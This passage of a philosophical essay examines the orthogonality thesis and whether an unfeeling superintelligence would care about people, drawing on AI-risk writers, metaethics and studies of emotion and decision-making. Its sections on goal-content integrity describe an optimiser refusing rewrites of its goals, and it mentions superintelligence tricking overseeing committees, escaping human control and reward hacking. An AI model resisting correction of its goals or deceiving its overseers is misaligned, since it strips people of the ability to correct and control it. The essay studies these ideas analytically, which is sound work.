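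These methods assume that people could copy human motives and then alter them without damaging the accompanying intelligence. This seems likely enough for modest changes, but it is much less certain for the charity worker, since we do not know how much of that person's skill depends on caring about people.

#### Superintelligence

Armstrong thinks the thesis looks most vulnerable for superintelligences that we could build, directly or through other machines, because the process that produces them might favour certain goals. He argues mainly against the idea that they would all end up with one of a few goals, and quotes someone online who asked how good a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry.

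His main argument is that designers would resist such convergence. A designer who wanted paperclips, and suspected that superintelligent machines tended to drift towards compassion, would do everything possible to prevent that drift. For all superintelligences to converge on a few goals, every such attempt would have to fail, including attempts by self-improving machines to preserve their goals.

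*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* somewhat weakens the self-improvement case, because it denies that an agent must preserve its goals to be rational. But this objection does not apply to a human designer, since a person who wants paperclips and builds a machine to make them is just choosing a means to an end. There is also no reason to think that a machine whose goal drifted would drift towards kindness. Armstrong similarly asks why accidents in building machines should lead to fewer goals rather than more.

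He also imagines an "oracle", a superintelligence that only answers questions. A human-level AI with any goal could query the oracle about the results of each possible action, then choose the action that best serves its goal. Together they would form a superintelligent system with that goal. This argument assumes that the ability to predict can be built separately from the goals it serves. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) disputes that assumption.

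Another version puts a committee of human-level AIs in charge of a superintelligence, to check that everything it does serves their goal. Armstrong accepts that this would fail if the superintelligence was clever enough to trick any possible committee.

He thinks this makes the thesis more likely but does not prove it for machines that people could actually build. He says the thesis is mainly a warning to AI designers that intelligence does not guarantee good goals.

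### The gap between possible and probable

The orthogonality thesis is about which goals a superintelligence could have, not how likely it is to have them. It could be true even if 999 in every 1,000 superintelligences turned out kind, or if none did.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people often conflate three claims. The weakest is that almost any goal could in theory go with high intelligence. A stronger one is that there is a substantial chance that AI will be unfriendly. The strongest is that intelligence and goals have almost nothing to do with each other, so a superintelligence is nearly certain to want something incompatible with human life. According to the post, Bostrom and Armstrong defend only the first claim, and their arguments have virtually no bearing on how likely any goal is. The author also ran an informal poll about what the thesis implies. Of 16 people,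 14 chose the answer that intelligence and goals have no relationship or only an extremely weak one. When the author reworded the question, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility, so the wording may explain much of the confusion.

The post gives several reasons why intelligence and decent goals might go together in practice. The simplest is that nearly everyone who builds AI wants it to be safe for people, and making it safe may not be much harder than giving it any other goal. Another is that a machine might be unable to understand social life well without acquiring some real sense of social responsibility. A commenter borrows an example from the researcher Ben Garfinkel, that we could in principle build cars to pursue any goal, but we can infer almost nothing from this about the cars people will make.

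The risk argument usually rests on more than the thesis. Yudkowsky's summary, which the same commenter quotes, adds instrumental convergence and the claim that AI might become much more capable very quickly. *AGI Ruin*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, similarly lists orthogonality as one of three sources of the danger.

A comment on *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment*, a LessWrong post, also defends the original arguments as evidence. It argues that when people knew very little about future AI, the range of goals it could have was one reasonable place to start, and rightly made them more worried. This seems right, but that starting point should count for less as we learn more about how companies build AI systems and how those systems behave.

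Whether an agent could have a goal is a separate question from how hard that goal is to pursue or build into a machine. Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. In the weak form, an intelligent agent could exist for any goal that is feasible to pursue. In the strong form, such an agent also need not be any more complicated or less efficient than its goal requires. If the strong form is true, a paperclip maximiser would not be handicapped by the pointlessness of its goal.

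Paul Christiano, in the comments on Arbital, thinks that 99 per cent confidence in the thesis is far too high. He suggests, for example, that machines whose only goal is to spread their influence might have an advantage over machines with any other goal, because they would not have to spend effort controlling their internal processes. In a rough model of a race between two projects, he estimates that a project 5 per cent less productive than its rival would still have about a 48 per cent chance of winning, although the disadvantage could grow over a longer race. He also warns that if the strong form of the thesis is false, human values are more likely than paperclips to be the harder goal. People who hope the thesis is false therefore have reason for caution, because it could be false in a way that makes things worse.

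### An emotionless guardian of the forest

The thesis applies to kind goals as much as to pointless ones. If one superintelligence can have the final goal of making paperclips, another can have the final goal of keeping forests standing, and neither needs any emotion. Suppose we gave the forest optimiser a score that rose steeply with every hectare it kept, and a planner far better than any human. It would predict fires, outbid loggers and breed trees that could survive new diseases, and it might feel nothing about any of them. A machine could protect people with the same skill and lack of feeling. According to Arbital, the thesis implies that a nice AI can be built. It also implies that an attempt to build one can fail, and that the resulting AI would not become nice of its own accord.

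The thesis therefore contradicts the claim that an emotionless superintelligence *could not* have nature or human welfare as a final goal. Version B makes the weaker claim that it would not have such a goal unless someone gave it one. To get from the thesis to version B, we need a further premise about how machines acquire their goals.

The orthogonality thesis gives even the premise about intelligence less support than it seems to. As Tarsney puts it, the thesis implies that high intelligence doesn't guarantee any particular final goal, such as human welfare. But intelligence could still make concern for people more likely in the kinds of machines people tend to build.

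Bostrom mentions two ways we might predict a machine's goals from its origins. Its designers might succeed in giving it the goal they chose, or a digital copy of a human brain might inherit that person's motives. A copy of a marine biologist could care about whales without anyone programming it to. But a faithful copy would presumably also have the functional side of the biologist's emotions, so it would be a poor example of an emotionless machine.

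Dung looks at reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to get as much reward as it can. Developers use this training method in most leading AI systems. He argues that people can train a system to excel at earning almost any reward, however silly. Some systems that play video games have learned to circle endlessly because this earned points, instead of playing the game as intended. If the reward determines the goal, as Dung thinks it does in at least one useful sense, then a system's skill and goals can vary independently, much as the thesis says.

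He leaves open whether a system could learn a very wide range of difficult real-world tasks from any reward, or only from some. He also doubts that the argument covers every method of training. If a machine could learn to work well with people only by learning to care about them a little, its training would restrict its goals in a way that helps us. The systems that went round in circles also bear on version B. Nobody meant them to behave like that, so training can evidently give a machine something like a goal by accident. The goal was worthless in these cases, but there is no obvious reason why a better one could not arise in the same way.

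### The obliqueness thesis

In *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), Jessica Taylor doubts that minds divide neatly into a part that knows things and a part that wants things, though both sides of this dispute usually talk as if they do. She rejects both the strong form of orthogonality and the opposite view, which she calls the diagonality thesis, that final goals tend to converge on a single point as intelligence increases. Her own view, the obliqueness thesis, is that an agent's values tend to change as it becomes more intelligent, but that different agents need not end up with the same ones.

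One of Taylor's reasons is that we have to describe a goal in terms of some theory of what exists, and more intelligent agents change their theories. A machine that set out to protect "forests" might learn so much about fungi, soil and genes that the word no longer matched anything in its best account of the world. It would have to decide whether a plantation or a perfect simulation counted as a forest, and its original goal might not determine the answer. Taylor has looked for a satisfactory way to carry an old goal over into a new theory, and doubts that one exists.

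Another reason comes from the mathematics of decisions. Take the planning program that drained a marsh for an expected utility of 400. It expected to gain 500 in a dry year and, in the one-in-ten case of a flood, to lose 500 overall:

0.9 × 500 − 0.1 × 500 = 400

Now imagine a second program that gives floods twice as much weight relative to dry years, which raises their probability to 2/11. It also counts everything that happens in a flood at half its value, so the loss of 500 becomes a loss of 250. Its score for draining the marsh is

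9/11 × 500 − 2/11 × 250 ≈ 364

The score of every other action shrinks in the same proportion, so the two programs always make the same choice. An observer could not tell which program rated floods as less likely and which rated them as less bad. Taylor concludes that the values we attribute to an agent depend partly on the beliefs we attribute to it, and nobody thinks beliefs are independent of intelligence.

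She rightly considers this argument weaker than some of her others. An engineer who could read both programs would see at once which numbers were probabilities and which were values. The argument is stronger when applied to a neural network or a human brain, where nobody can simply look up the two sets of numbers.

Taylor also points out that thinking changes what people value, including the values they act on. People who reflect a great deal on ethics often come to reject distinctions they used to find natural, and she gives the philosopher Peter Singer as an example. She guesses that values and intelligence are only about three degrees apart, or "almost diagonal", but admits that it is unclear what this number would mean.

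The researcher Wei Dai replied in the comments that alignment seems as important as ever, as long as superintelligences do not all end up with the same values and we could accept only some of those values. Taylor answered that it matters less than before, because people have less influence over the result. If she is right, nobody can give a superintelligence present human values and expect them to survive unchanged. She says explicitly that her view does not imply that a superintelligence would be good.

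Bostrom's thesis could also be true even if Taylor is mostly right, because a strong tendency for values to change does not make any particular combination of intelligence and goals impossible. Her view is a stronger objection to forecasts that treat goals and intelligence as independent. Even in forecasting, though, knowing that a machine's values will shift gives little guidance about whether it would value forests or people unless we also know the direction of the shift.

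*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a LessWrong post from April 2026, argues that competition among self-improving machines would increasingly favour those that value intelligence itself. It accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist, and that intelligence does not bring human morality with it. But it argues that a machine that had to keep serving such a trivial goal would tend to lose, because it would have to keep working out how to use its growing knowledge of physics to make paperclips, while its rivals put the same effort into becoming more capable.

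One commenter answered that ants are very successful without being clever, and that huge numbers of simple programs that copied themselves quickly might beat a few brilliant ones. The post concedes that a machine with a stupid goal might win early and then suppress all its rivals, but doubts that such a machine could ever stop needing to get cleverer. Even if competition does favor intelligence, a machine that valued intelligence above everything else would still have uses for the land under a forest, and so a reason to clear it.

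## Whether moral reasoning alone would produce concern for people

Version B assumes that an emotionless machine could not reason its way into caring about people. Anyone who believes in moral truths has grounds to doubt this. If cruelty really is wrong, a superintelligence might discover that, much as it might discover a new law of physics, and then treat people well because it understood that it should. It would not need to feel anything, and nobody would need to have given it that concern.

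### The argument from moral truths

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Häggström sets out what such an argument would need, although he doubts that it succeeds. Applied to people, the argument has these steps.

1. Some moral claims are true independently of anyone's attitudes. (This is moral realism.)
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would come to know these truths.
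3. An agent that sincerely judges an act right necessarily has some motivation to do it. (This is moral internalism.)
4. The moral truths require agents to protect people.
5. Therefore a sufficiently intelligent agent would have some motivation to protect people.

None of the premises is about emotion. Realism means that there are moral facts for the machine to discover, and not only the various moral opinions that people hold. Without internalism, the machine might learn that killing is wrong as it would learn the melting point of lead, without the knowledge affecting what it does.

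Both views have respectable support, but fewer philosophers accept both. Dung cites a large 2020 survey of philosophers in which about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards realism and about 41 per cent internalism. No more than that 41 per cent can have favoured both, and the figure would be about 27 per cent if the two views were unrelated. The actual figure is probably lower still, since Dung thinks realists are especially likely to reject internalism.

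The conclusion is only that the agent would have some motivation to act morally, which a stronger desire for paperclips could outweigh. Häggström's version therefore depends on a stronger form of internalism, in which knowing the moral truth compels an agent to act on it. He calls the full set of assumptions the "Moral Realism Tall Order".

The premise that morality requires protecting people is also uncertain. Häggström cites Bostrom's discussion in *Superintelligence* (2014) of what would follow if hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and suffering matter, were true. A machine that acted on this view would have strong reasons to turn all the matter it could reach into whatever produced the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are very inefficient by that measure, so the machine would kill us. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which almost all of the accessible universe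 went to this project and people kept the Milky Way. Dung thinks that if our extinction were morally good, we probably ought not to resist it. The hope that moral discovery would save humanity therefore also depends on which moral theory is true.

Even if the bet succeeds, the machine might still protect people only because it was the right thing to do, as a conscientious official follows a rule, which seems a little short of caring about them for their own sake. But this machine would be much safer than one that needed people for their labour, because no invention could remove its reason for protecting them, in the way that the refrigeration plant removed the need for the forest's cooling.

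### The amoralist

Philosophers would call a professor of moral philosophy an *amoralist* if she wrote excellent papers on the duty to help strangers and gave friends wise advice, but had no interest at all in doing what is right. If amoralists are possible, an agent can apparently have any amount of moral knowledge without being motivated to act on it.

Internalists usually accept that someone could behave like the professor, but they deny that such a person sincerely judges anything to be right. The philosopher R. M. Hare suggested that such a person uses "ought" as if in inverted commas, to mean roughly what other people call obligatory. Others think such a person has not fully mastered moral concepts, as someone blind from birth might use the word "red" correctly without quite knowing what red is.

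Dung argues that this defence of internalism makes it useless as protection against a machine. On his reading, internalists are telling us when to call something a moral judgement, not predicting how studying morality will affect whoever does it. A superintelligence might say that killing is wrong and then kill everyone to make paperclips. Internalists would say that it had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but this would not have prevented the deaths.

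The realist therefore seems to use "know" in two senses. A superintelligence would surely know about morality in the professor's sense, because it could learn that much from reading and watching people. But the internalist's premise applies only to a fuller kind of knowledge that includes being moved by morality, and it is not clear why intelligence would guarantee that.

Bostrom allows for a machine that misses moral facts and is still superb at prediction and planning. A realist could reply that a machine without the fuller knowledge is less intelligent than we supposed, because it has missed some truths. To answer Bostrom, though, the realist would also have to show that missing these truths would make the machine worse at something else, such as predicting people or designing factories.

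Many internalists hold the weaker view that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational. A machine might be neither, and it would be odd to describe a paperclip maximiser as psychologically normal.

Perhaps nobody can fully grasp why agony is bad without having been in pain. If so, an unfeeling machine could not acquire the knowledge that is supposed to motivate it, and those who say that morality depends on emotion would be partly right. This is not settled, though, since people often recognise that a kind of suffering is bad without having experienced it.

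### Kant's appeal to reason

Immanuel Kant would have said that the amoralist reasons badly. He held that greater rationality brings both better moral insight and a stronger motive to act on it, a view Hume rejected (Müller and Cannon, 2021, *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*).

On one common reading, Kant argues that whenever I choose a goal because I think it worth pursuing, I treat my own capacity to choose goals by reason as something that matters in itself. The reason it matters cannot be that it is mine, because everyone else could say the same of theirs. So if my capacity gives others a reason not to use me as a mere tool, theirs gives me the same reason not to use them that way. I must therefore treat every person as an end, and never merely as a means.

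This reasoning does not start from sympathy. Kant described respect for the moral law as a feeling, but one that reason itself produces. He also thought that a perfectly rational being, with no conflicting desires, would follow the moral law without feeling constrained by it. On his view, a lack of emotion might even be an advantage.

But the argument applies only to an agent that can step back from a goal and ask whether there is any reason to pursue it, and that values its own capacity to choose. A paperclip maximiser need not value that capacity. If it could make more paperclips by replacing itself with a mindless machine, it would do so. Because it treats its own reason as a tool, it can treat ours the same way without being inconsistent.

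For moral reasoning to produce concern for people, the agent must also want to justify itself. I contradict myself if I say that everyone ought to respect my goals just because I am a rational being, and then disregard yours. A machine avoids this contradiction if it never claims that anyone *ought* to respect its goals. It might predict that people will resist and act to stop them, without thinking that they wrong it by resisting.

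The twentieth-century philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that any agent needs freedom and some basic well-being to pursue its purposes, and must therefore claim a right to them. Since the agent bases this claim only on being an agent with purposes, he reasoned, it must grant the same right to every other such agent. The step from needing something to claiming a right to it is doubtful. A chess program, for example, needs electricity to win, but it does not have to think that anyone owes it electricity.

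Kantian reasoning may well bind a being that already sees itself as answerable to others. Most people see themselves this way, and someone might build a machine that does too. Kantian reasoning would not directly protect a forest, since trees do not choose goals.

### Two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon ask what would stop a superintelligence from thinking about whether its goal was any good. They reconstruct the usual argument for existential risk from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis. They think both are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

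A machine that could escape our control would need *general* intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. The orthogonality thesis concerns *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. An argument whose premises switch between these two meanings of "intelligence" is invalid, just as it is invalid to argue that feathers are light, nothing light is dark, and so no feather is dark.

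Müller and Cannon base their case on how a narrow machine could become dangerous. A chess program considers only moves on the board. To threaten anyone, it would have to take a wider view and realise that it could win more often by securing its power supply or getting rid of its opponents. They then imagine a vastly improved program for the board game Go. People who warn about AI suppose that it could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", and even that killing everyone would improve its chances, but not that it would ever conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to draw the line there.

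They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out orders, and general intelligence to an army's commander, who keeps working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. The comparison doesn't quite establish their point, because a commander who gives up a battle is still trying to win the war, and could be brilliant at it without ever asking whether the war is just.

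Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A wider view is useful for almost any goal, so a machine whose only goal was to win at Go would still have reason to learn about power stations, human psychology and moral philosophy. He agrees with Müller and Cannon that no thought would be beyond such a machine, but considering a claim doesn't mean accepting it. A superintelligence could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, and it would conclude that it isn't.

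The same could be true of the claim that "killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal". If a machine's utility depends only on how many games of Go it wins, killing everyone without changing its wins has exactly zero utility, so good reasoning would lead the machine to reject the claim.

Häggström notes that this reply defines "utility" in terms of the machine's own goal. If some outcomes are objectively better than others, the machine might discover that too. But this argument assumes moral realism, and it also needs internalism to explain why the discovery would change what the machine does. Müller and Cannon's objection therefore seems to depend on the realist's argument rather than reach the same conclusion independently.

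He is less convincing when he suggests that human flexibility about goals reflects confusion about what we want. Some people do try one purpose after another because they don't know themselves well, but others give up meat after visiting a slaughterhouse, and the visit doesn't seem to have made them more confused.

Müller and Cannon conclude that nobody has yet given a sound argument for existential risk from superintelligence, though they acknowledge they may be mistaken. They also accept that a very capable machine with only instrumental intelligence could do great damage if people designed or used it badly. So even if they are right, a machine could be dangerous without being capable of moral reflection.

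### Why an agent would usually keep its goal

An agent that can reflect on its goal still needs a standard to judge it by, and normally its only standard is the goal itself. An agent is more likely to achieve its current goal if it keeps that goal, so Bostrom infers that most agents would try to prevent changes to their final goals. He calls this *goal-content integrity*.

In its simplest form, the forest optimiser scored only output, so it cleared all 100 hectares and produced 1,000 units. Suppose someone offers to rewrite it so that it also values r hectares of standing forest at 100√r. It can predict that its rewritten self would keep 25 hectares and produce only 750 units. That would lower its present score by 250 units, so it refuses, even though it may understand perfectly well why someone would love a forest.

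Goal-content integrity would protect a kind goal as well as a destructive one. The rewritten optimiser would refuse to change back because it would score 25 hectares of forest and 750 units of output at 1,250, and total clearance at only 1,000.

Suppose the person offering the rewrite also promises 300 units of output in return. The original optimiser would agree, because it would expect 750 + 300 = 1,050 units rather than 1,000. Häggström gives another example, in which a more powerful machine captures a paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. The captor will destroy it and every paperclip in sight if it refuses, but if it agrees, the captor will maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips the size of Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain. The paperclip maximiser adopts the new goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

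Bostrom describes several other exceptions. If others can see an agent's goals and refuse to make deals with it, the agent might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal. Others might want it to have different goals, which could give it a reason to please or frustrate them. It might already have a final goal about its own character, such as becoming compassionate. It might also discard a part of its utility function that took up too much memory and was unlikely ever to affect a decision. A machine could lose its concern for some very rare species this way, without being persuaded by any argument.

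Because of the exception for promises, an agent could begin with no regard for others and end up valuing honesty towards them for its own sake. But it would do this only if others could check its goals and had something to offer, so the limits of trade would apply too.

People change their final goals more readily than this picture suggests. Bostrom gives the example of someone who doesn't care much about children but decides to have one, expecting to love the child for its own sake. Dung offers two explanations of why machines might differ. Our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we do not revise either. Or training may fix a machine's final goals independently of its reasoning, while ours are more open to reflection. The first explanation is hard to reconcile with hunger strikes, in which people put a cause above their drive for food. The second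 is more plausible, but it depends on how a machine is built, so it could be true of some machines and not others.

Some philosophers, including Southan, Ward and Semler, also deny that rationality requires agents to preserve their goals. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser could not see that preserving ecosystems was a better goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that a machine that switched for that reason would never have been a true paperclip maximiser. Its goal must have been to make paperclips only until it found something worthier. He later recognised that this answer is slightly circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence can have a fixed final goal, which someone who accepts the Tall Order would deny.

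Goal-content integrity therefore can't refute the argument from moral truths. But if that argument fails, goal-content integrity explains why reflection alone is unlikely to make a machine care about people. Lindenfors's machine, built to look for worthier goals, is worth taking seriously as a design. It would respond to moral arguments, although its builders would have supplied the motive to do so.

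### Whether learning about people teaches concern for them

Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, suggests that the ability to respond to ethical considerations may share a root with the ability to learn about the world. If so, removing a machine's ethical ability would also damage its general intelligence. This differs from the common view of ethics as a separate part that engineers could add to a finished intelligence or remove without harming the rest. Railton's proposed connection between ethics and intelligence does not depend on moral truths.

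He draws much of his evidence from small children. A baby depends on the people around her and has to predict what they will do, so she gradually learns to represent what they want and know, even when it differs from what she wants and knows. From this she can also work out what would help or hurt them. In their second year, children will try to help a stranger who is struggling with a task, without being promised a reward. By three or four, children in a range of cultures resist adults' rules when they think the rules are harmful or unfair.

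Railton also thinks cooperation is part of human intelligence. A child who refused to trust anyone until they had proved reliable would miss the experiences she needed to learn whom to trust. Two-year-old humans and chimpanzees reportedly solve problems alone about equally well, but the children can work together and share the rewards. A selfish person may do well by exploiting a community that shares knowledge, but a population of such people would have trouble building one. Railton gives the example of self-driving cars, which would learn to drive safely much faster if they shared their data than if each kept it for its own advantage.

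Moral judgement may draw on these general skills. Railton polled his students at the University of Michigan about a runaway trolley that will kill five people. Typically, 70 to 80 per cent said they would trust a roommate less for pushing a man off a footbridge to stop it. Most said their trust would not change if the roommate had pulled a lever that diverted it towards one person. Railton thinks the students were asking what kind of person would do such a thing, as they would when predicting how a roommate will behave. He describes these polls as suggestive only.

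Railton argues that none of this requires a machine to have feelings. Companies and governments make agreements and hold themselves to rules without a unified consciousness. A machine could likewise model another being's state without reliving it, provided it gave "intrinsic weight" to that being's goals when it made decisions. But giving that weight is the concern in question, and its origin still has to be explained. An accurate model of what other people want is not enough to produce it, since a fraudster also needs such a model to rob them.

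Dung similarly replies that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence might therefore be the best moral philosopher ever and still want only paperclips.

This counters the view that moral skill automatically brings moral concern. It is less effective against Railton, who is talking about how minds *develop*. If children acquire trust and helpfulness while learning to predict people, a machine that learned the same way might acquire them too, and they would be among its goals from the start.

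The children in Railton's account, however, begin life curious and inclined to trust, and he proposes giving machines similar starting dispositions. A machine that became considerate in this way would owe part of its concern to the people who chose those dispositions, which is close to what version B allows.

Dung reports historical evidence that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson offers for a link between intelligence and morality. Very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis, and most of the outstanding researchers in Germany and Austria left and spoke out against Hitler. But many of them were Jewish and lost their posts under a 1933 law, so they had strong reasons to oppose the regime apart from their intelligence. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, both Nobel laureates in physics, supported it enthusiastically. Even a strong link among scientists would be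 weak evidence about machines, because the scientists had human emotions and upbringings as well as intelligence.

### What people assume about intelligent machines

Many people expect a more intelligent machine to be more moral, as Myers and Everett found in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026). They ran nine studies with about 3,900 people in Britain and registered their plans for each before collecting the data.

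In one study, 695 people read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI. They expected the character to be more moral if they had read that experts rated its intelligence extremely high rather than very low. In another study, of 739 people, some rated the character's morality before and after a scientific breakthrough made it vastly more intelligent. On a seven-point scale, their ratings rose by about 0.2 points for Tom and about 1.1 points for OmegaAI.

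It is reasonable to expect a more intelligent machine to know more about morality, as the amoral professor does. Myers and Everett therefore separated moral competence, such as understanding norms and predicting harm, from moral motivation, such as wanting to help and to avoid harm. They also told participants to treat intelligence as only the ability to achieve goals, whatever those goals were. This is very nearly Bostrom's definition, so someone who accepts the orthogonality thesis would see no reason for moral motivation to rise with intelligence.

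After 362 people read about a sudden increase in this ability, their ratings of moral competence rose by about 2.4 points. Their ratings of moral motivation also rose, by about 0.8 points for Tom and roughly twice as much for OmegaAI. Trust in OmegaAI increased sharply, while trust in Tom barely changed. The researchers also asked another 365 people directly how such an increase would affect either Tom or OmegaAI, and both groups expected it to strengthen moral motivation.

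People thought a more intelligent AI could still be dangerous. In that last study, those who read about OmegaAI expected it to become both more trustworthy and more dangerous. The results on danger varied from study to study.

The measure of motivation may slightly exaggerate what people believe, because one of its three questions was about fairness, including being unbiased and impartial. Someone might expect a clever machine to be impartial because it has no friends to favour, without thinking that it cares about anyone. The studies also used short descriptions of imaginary agents, and people might respond differently to an AI they had worked with.

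Myers and Everett accept that more capable AI systems currently tend to agree better with human moral judgements. They attribute this largely to companies' efforts to train their models to behave well. They warn that if the public credits intelligence instead, people may stop demanding the safety work that produces the good behaviour.

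## What emotion contributes to human decisions and concern

The argument for version B relies on the assumption that human concern for others comes from emotion. Version A is the broader claim that a mind without emotion would value nothing. People who have lost part of their capacity for emotion through injury or illness provide a partial test of both ideas. If they stop making decisions, that is evidence for version A. If they still make decisions but stop caring about other people, that supports only the narrower idea that human concern depends on emotion.

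### Elliot

Writers on this subject cite one patient more than any other, a man Damasio calls Elliot in *Descartes' Error* (1994). He had a family and a successful career until his thirties, when a tumour grew to the size of a small orange beneath his frontal lobes. Surgeons removed it, along with the brain tissue it had damaged. Most of the lost tissue was in the *ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, the lower middle part of the front of the brain, above the eye sockets.

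Elliot recovered physically but could no longer run his life. If he had to sort a client's documents, he might spend an afternoon deciding whether to arrange them by date or by size, or start reading one and keep reading it for the rest of the day. He lost his job and then several others. Against his friends' advice, he put all his savings into a business with a disreputable partner and lost them. He divorced, remarried briefly and divorced again.

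Elliot's intelligence seemed intact. He scored well above average on IQ tests, and he could make a sensible guess at how many giraffes live in New York City, a kind of question that people with frontal lobe damage often struggle with. But he described the collapse of his life so calmly that Damasio felt more upset than Elliot appeared to be. After looking at pictures of burning houses and people about to drown, Elliot said that such things used to stir strong feelings in him but no longer did.

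Damasio's colleagues tested whether the patient had forgotten how people ought to behave and found that he had not. He could think of as many ways as anyone else to placate a spouse after breaking a flower pot. He was better than the comparison group at considering what might happen if someone kept extra money a bank teller had given them by mistake. He also reasoned at an advanced level about whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. Yet after listing plenty of sensible options in one session, he said, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!"

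Another patient with similar damage drove to the laboratory on an icy day. The driver ahead of him panicked, braked and slid into a ditch, but he drove calmly across the same patch of ice. The next day Damasio offered him two dates for his next visit. He spent almost half an hour comparing them, considering his other engagements and the possible weather. The researchers finally told him to come on the second date, and he said that was fine and left.

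By the time he wrote the book, Damasio had studied twelve patients with damage like Elliot's. All of them made poor decisions and had flattened emotions.

### The somatic marker hypothesis

Damasio proposes that bodily signals, which he calls *somatic markers*, label options as good or bad. Suppose a charming business partner once cheated you, and your stomach tightened when you found out. Your ventromedial cortex stores a link between that kind of situation and that bodily state. When another charming stranger proposes a deal years later, the link makes your stomach tighten again, or makes your brain simulate the tightening without involving the body. The deal then looks bad before you have worked out the odds, so you can reject it quickly and reason about the remaining options.

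Damasio (1996), in *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, argues that without these markers all the options look about equally good. The person then has to compare them by logic alone, which is slow and often goes wrong. This would explain the half hour the other patient spent comparing two appointment dates.

Damasio thinks that a somatic marker can direct our attention or put us off an option without our noticing, and that many everyday decisions involve no feeling at all. His hypothesis is therefore at least as much about functional emotion as about feeling. Even if it is right, it doesn't follow that a machine would have to feel anything to decide.

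The somatic marker hypothesis is also less definite than it sounds. Linquist and Bartol, in *Two Myths About Somatic Markers*, count at least 38 versions of it in the writings of Damasio and his colleagues. Markers might be necessary for decisions or merely helpful. They might make decisions faster, more accurate or both. They might help a person notice that a decision is due, think of options, weigh them, or act on the choice. Elliot's behaviour supports different versions, because he was sometimes endlessly indecisive and sometimes rash.

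Linquist and Bartol think Elliot could probably still weigh options. When researchers asked him whether a psychiatrist was right to refuse to treat a shipwrecked man who had killed and eaten his companion, he answered without hesitation that the refusal was wrong, because a psychiatrist's duty is to treat patients, not judge them. Someone who could not evaluate options should have struggled with this question. But Elliot also needed prompting to start his day, as if his plans did not motivate him to act. On this reading, his injury damaged his motivation, or his ability to notice when he needed to make a decision, more than his judgement.

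### The Iowa gambling task

Damasio's group needed a laboratory test that Elliot and patients like him would fail. In the Iowa gambling task, a player starts with a loan of $2,000 in play money and turns over cards from four decks, trying to make as much profit as possible. Every card pays something, but some also carry a penalty. The player does not know the penalties in advance, or that the game will stop after 100 cards.

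| Deck | Payment per card | Penalties in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, totalling $1,250 | Loss of $250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | Loss of $250 |
| C | $50 | Five, totalling $250 | Gain of $250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | Gain of $250 |

The decks that pay more per card therefore lose money in the long run. Damasio reports results for 44 healthy people and six patients with ventromedial damage. The healthy players tried all the decks, began to favour C and D, and settled on them by about halfway through the game. The patients kept returning to A and B until they lost the whole loan and had to borrow more.

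His group also measured the electrical conductance of the players' skin, which rises slightly when emotion makes people sweat. Healthy players began to show a response in the few seconds before they took a card from a bad deck. The patients showed no response beforehand, although they reacted normally when they lost money. Damasio interpreted this early response as a somatic marker and thought it appeared well before the players had any idea which decks were bad.

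This last claim has not held up well. The original researchers tested what players knew by asking them to say all they knew about the game and how they felt about it, according to the review *Emotion-based learning* (2014). Such general questions might miss some of what people know. Tiago Maia and James McClelland asked more specific questions in 2004 and found that players who chose well usually knew which decks were better. Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, tested players' knowledge after every ten cards while recording their skin responses. Players' choices improved after they had learned useful things about the decks, and the improvement did not depend on earlier skin responses that differed between good and bad decks.

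*Performance Under Stress* (2018) found that unstressed players could already rate the decks well enough to guide their choices after the first block of cards. The study acknowledges that regularly asking people to rate the decks may make them think harder about the game than they otherwise would. But people can at least learn to play well by conscious reasoning, without a bodily hunch.

The task has other problems. Deck B has only one penalty in ten cards, and in the original order it is the ninth card. *Is deck B a disadvantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* discusses several studies in which healthy players liked this supposedly bad deck. The order of the cards may also explain part of the patients' failure. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reported in 2005 that patients with ventromedial damage played normally when the bad decks showed their heavy losses from the start. This suggests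 that the patients had trouble abandoning a good first impression, a narrower problem than being unable to sense what is bad for them.

*The somatic marker hypothesis* (Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence, 2006) reviewed the evidence and concluded that the theory was elegant but needed more support. It also raised the possibility that the patients do not care enough about bad outcomes to avoid them. If so, the patients could predict and even rank the outcomes, but the ranking would have little influence on what they did.

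This evidence gives version A little support. Elliot started businesses, married again and collected junk. The patients in the gambling task consistently chose the decks that paid more immediately. These people wanted things and acted on those wants, often disastrously. They also kept some emotion, since they reacted to losing money and occasionally lost their tempers. Nobody has studied a person with no emotion at all, so it remains possible that such a person would do nothing.

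### Acquired sociopathy

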